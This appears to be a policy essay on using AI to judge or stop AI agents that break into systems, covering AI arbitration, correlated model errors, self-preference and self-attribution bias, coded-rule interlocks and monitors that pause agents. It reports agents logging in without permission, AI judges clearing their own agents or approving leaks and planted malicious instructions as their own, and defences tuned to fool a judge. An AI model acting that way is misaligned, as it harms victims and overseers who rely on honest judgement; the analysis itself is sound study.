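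The larger problem for a case about an AI agent's break-in is that both experiments gave participants the facts, so they only had to apply the law. A trial over the Hugging Face break-in would depend largely on disputed facts, such as what OpenAI's staff believed on 27 June when they let the test continue. A model could apply a hacking statute perfectly and still judge poorly whether a witness is telling the truth.

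An AI judge's verdict can also depend on details that should make no difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight models that compared pairs of answers. The more accurate models were less affected by the order of the answers, but even MiniMax-M2.7, a relatively strong judge, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was swapped. A court could run every case in both orders, which it cannot do with a human judge, and pass the case to a person if the verdict changed.

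### AI in courts and arbitration today

Most US federal judges now use AI in their work, mainly for tasks such as legal research, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Fewer than 5% of those who use it use it to inform or make decisions. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy and disclosed this in the ruling, though the case was decided on other grounds.

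Higher courts are wary of judges using AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) describes a trial judge who told a newspaper about using AI in an election-law case. The appeals court responded by quoting a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

Other countries have gone a little further. Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak are piloting a system that recommends a range of sentences based on similar past cases, and the judge can reject its recommendation. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) points out that Estonia's justice ministry has formally denied developing a "robot judge", though the press often reports that the country has one.

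Private arbitration, where parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute, has come closest to using an AI judge. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It handles two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 arbitration awards from past construction cases, Mayer Brown (2025) reports. Both sides must opt in, and the case must have begun after 3 November 2025, according to Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG.

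The system only drafts an award, which a human arbitrator trained by the AAA then reviews. The AAA therefore says in its question-and-answer sheet (2025) that the AI does not decide cases on its own. In the same sheet, it advertises savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time. These figures look like estimates, because the system had not issued an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm expected the AAA to extend the system to other kinds of dispute later that year.

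Even a wider version would rarely help the victim of a break-in, who usually has no contract with the agent's operator and so no agreement to arbitrate. In the consultancy example, it would suit the dispute between the consultancy and the software company over who should bear the cost, because they have a contract and most of their evidence would be documents.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. Similar systems used in arbitration and other out-of-court procedures are also high-risk if the outcome has legal effects. Systems that only do administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk. A high-risk system must keep logs and allow effective human oversight, and the Act's preamble states that a human must make the final decision. An amendment has postponed these duties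 to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The category covers tools for courts and similar bodies, so it would not cover a software company's own monitor that pauses an agent. EU law therefore already treats a machine that stops another machine differently from one that helps decide a legal case, though its drafters may not have intended this.

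### When the accused is also an AI system

The case for an AI judge is strongest when the evidence is an agent's logs. A judge who spent one minute on each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered would need more than seven working weeks to read them. The company's staff reviewed them in hours with a language model.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) also argues that if one or a few AI systems decided the huge numbers of individual cases that some government agencies handle, officials could test and correct them more rigorously than they can test thousands of human adjudicators. A court could similarly give an AI judge a thousand invented break-ins with known answers and measure how often it was wrong.

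Most of these advantages don't require the AI to decide anything. It could search the logs and explain them, as an expert witness would, while a person ruled on the case. Letting the AI rule as well has four drawbacks, which are especially serious when one AI system judges another.

#### Shared errors

An AI judge may make the same mistakes as the AI it is judging, because developers train their models on similar material with similar methods. A second AI judge may miss them too. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared how 15 models with public weights assessed the same true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

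The chance that two judges make the same mistake depends on how often each errs and on how strongly their errors are correlated. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two AI judges wrongly clears 10% of the agents that broke the law. These error rates are invented, but the two correlations used in the table come from Gorbett and colleagues, who read the models' internal activity and measured 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

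| Pair of judges | Each wrongly clears | Correlation | Both wrongly clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different families | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, but more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Choosing a judge from a different company helps less than choosing a more accurate one. In the actual data, choosing a different company hardly helped. With one way of reading the models, pairs of models from different families shared slightly fewer errors than pairs from the same family (8.9% versus 9.8%), and with another they shared slightly more (8.9% versus 8.4%).

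A larger panel has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth about

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes

The equivalent figures for people were between 4.0 and 5.8. The AI panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven, so a unanimous AI jury would deserve much less confidence than it seemed to. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is very different from judging a break-in, but there is no obvious reason why errors would be more independent in a harder task.

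Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise. More accurate models make fewer mistakes overall, which counteracts this problem. But a judge might still accept a bad excuse because it would have reasoned the same way. For example, a judge built on Claude Mythos 5 might be convinced by that model's invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated.

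#### A preference for their own work

AI evaluators sometimes judge their own answers too leniently, even when the criteria are objective. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested models on whether answers met simple requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas. When an answer failed, some models were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it themselves. If such a model wrongly passed 10% of other models' failed answers, it would wrongly pass more than 15% of its own.

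The bias varied widely. On a coding test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures, although 97% of its verdicts overall were right. On a medical test, several models judged themselves more harshly than they judged others. Using a panel of five models reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Some researchers think AI judges' bias towards their own output is overstated. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that early studies confused bias with quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. Pombal and colleagues avoid this objection by counting only answers that objectively failed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined evidence that models favour AI-written text over human writing, and found that models share this preference but show no detectable extra preference for their own text. If so, a victim who wrote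 their own statement could be at a disadvantage against a company's AI-written defence, whichever company supplied the AI judge.

An AI judge's rating can also depend on whether an action is presented as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated the risk of an action either in a fresh conversation or in one where the action appeared as their own previous step. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the fresh conversation and at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction if the code appeared to be their own.

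Simply telling the model that it had written the code did not have this effect, and the bias mostly disappeared when another model or a person had really produced the action. An easy precaution would be to have a separate instance read the log from the beginning, as evidence about another agent, and never to let an agent assess its own conduct at the end of a task.

#### A judge supplied by the accused

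Letting a developer provide the judge for its own model is risky, even though the developer is often the only company that can read the model's logs easily. In the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues built, the dishonest platform always cleared its own agents, and the other organisations' agents never proposed removing them, although the rules allowed it.

A real developer could cheat less openly by trying a thousand versions of its defence on its own copy of the AI judge and submitting the one that worked best. A court would therefore need to choose the model itself, fix the version before the case began and give both sides equal access to it. Equal access would not make the judge harder to manipulate, but the victim could at least try the same thing.

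#### Nobody to answer for a wrong ruling

Most legal systems protect judges from paying damages for their mistakes, so a wrongly convicted company usually could not sue a human judge. But a human judge signs the ruling, has to defend it in public, and can lose the job for misconduct. If an AI judge ruled wrongly, the developer might blame the court for misusing the model, while the court might blame the developer for supplying a faulty one.

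The AAA deals with this by having a human arbitrator review each award. That works if the reviewer has time to disagree. If a reviewer approved hundreds of drafts a week, the AI would be making the decisions, even though the reviewer would be formally accountable for them.

The heads of several AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about delegating decisions to AI. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

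Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

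Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is helpful for deciding what an AI judge should do. Pausing one agent is much like a task, while deciding what a company owes its victims is part of governing. Pausing a model that hundreds of millions of people use is harder to classify, because it is technically simple but has political consequences.

### Checking each act against coded rules

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing most of the judging before an AI agent acts. A person would decide what the agent may do, and software would then apply that decision to each act at the agent's speed. The paper compares this to setting the prices at which shares are to be bought and sold. The trades happen later and automatically, but they are still the decisions of whoever set the prices.

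The scheme works in several steps.

1. A registry records the agent and ties it to an identified legal person. The public can look up the agent but not the person's name, which the registrar keeps and discloses when the law provides for it. An agent without a clear owner cannot register.
2. The owner writes a mandate for the agent in ordinary language and, where possible, in code. The mandate can also refer to statutes and court decisions, so that a change in the law changes the check.
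3. Before each act that the mandate covers, a program called the legal interlock compares the act with the rules. It can allow the act, deny it, forward the question to a central system that holds more information, or escalate it to a responsible person.
4. The interlock records the result, the time and the version of each rule it applied.
5. If the agent breaks its terms, the owner or an authority can revoke its credentials. This also cancels the credentials of any helper agents that it created, and other registered parties then refuse to deal with them.

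The interlock applies clear rules using ordinary code. For vaguer rules, such as a ban on misleading customers, a separate evaluator compares the proposed act with the rule's wording. That evaluator could have the same biases as any other AI judge, but the mandate can require it to refer doubtful acts to a person. If the person approves, the interlock carries out exactly the act they saw. If an agent floods its supervisor with requests, the system can narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver.

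Blycha and colleagues would keep courts to decide whatever the rules had not covered. Their scheme would give those courts a much better record than investigators had in July, when many of OpenAI's agents shared a single credential.

The proposal has substantial gaps. Governments have so far turned very little law into code, mostly simple rules about taxes and benefits. The interlock can enforce only the rules written into it, so an agent with a spending limit and a list of approved customers could still mislead those customers about prices. Like Leibo and colleagues' proposed registration scheme, the proposal would do little to stop an unregistered agent that gets in through a security flaw. A victim with no contract with the agent's owner would have to rely on the ordinary courts. Blycha and colleagues are still running simulations of their proposal, so there is no evidence yet about how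 much harm it would prevent.

### The consultancy's agent under three systems

Suppose the consultancy's agent reaches the other firm's login at 11 pm on Thursday, with the market report due on Friday.

Under the coded rules, the software company has registered the agent with a mandate that lets it log in only with passwords the consultancy supplied. When the agent tries another password, the interlock blocks the login, so the report has an incomplete table but there is no violation to judge.

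The outcome would be worse if the mandate were less clear. The interlock might send a request to the partner's phone, and the partner, tired and wanting the report, might approve it without reading it properly. The agent would then break in with a named person's recorded consent. That record would be evidence of a human guilty mind, which the original case lacked, although the partner could argue that the request did not make clear what the agent was about to do.

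If only human courts can judge the agent, nothing stops it on Thursday night. The other firm has to notice the login, trace it to the software company and find a lawyer. A judge can grant an urgent order within days, but only once the firm can say whom the order should bind. If tracing takes three weeks, the agent will have prepared three more reports, perhaps by the same method. The court is much better at the later stage, when it can question the partner and the software company's engineers, hear experts on the logs, and decide whether a careful company would have required approval for logins.

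In a mixed system, AI stops the agent and people decide everything after that. The software company's monitor flags the login and pauses the agent within seconds, though a small file may already be gone. An engineer checks the alert within 30 minutes, confirms that it is genuine, revokes the agent's passwords and warns the other firm. If the alert had been false, the pause would have delayed the report by half an hour. A judge settles any claim for compensation months later. An AI system may search the logs for the court, but both sides can check its work.

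| | Coded rules | Human courts alone | AI stops, people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent stops | Before it gets in | Days or weeks afterwards | Seconds afterwards |
| Who finds fault | A court, if anything goes wrong | A court | A court |
| Who is answerable for a mistaken stop | Whoever wrote or approved the rules | The judge who made the order | The software company |
| What could go wrong | Nobody wrote the rule that was needed | The victim never finds out | The monitor misses the login, or the file has already gone |

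The coded rules and the mixed system would work well together, since a monitor can catch some of what the rules omit. Both depend on companies choosing to install them, but a court can act against a company that has not installed them.

A mixed system also needs a rule about who can restart the agent. The software company loses money while its agent is paused, so it has a reason to call a genuine alert false. But if only a regulator could lift a pause, the agent would stay paused after every false alarm until an official acted. One compromise would be to let the company lift the first pause if it gave written reasons, but require an outsider's agreement if the same agent triggered another serious alert within a month.
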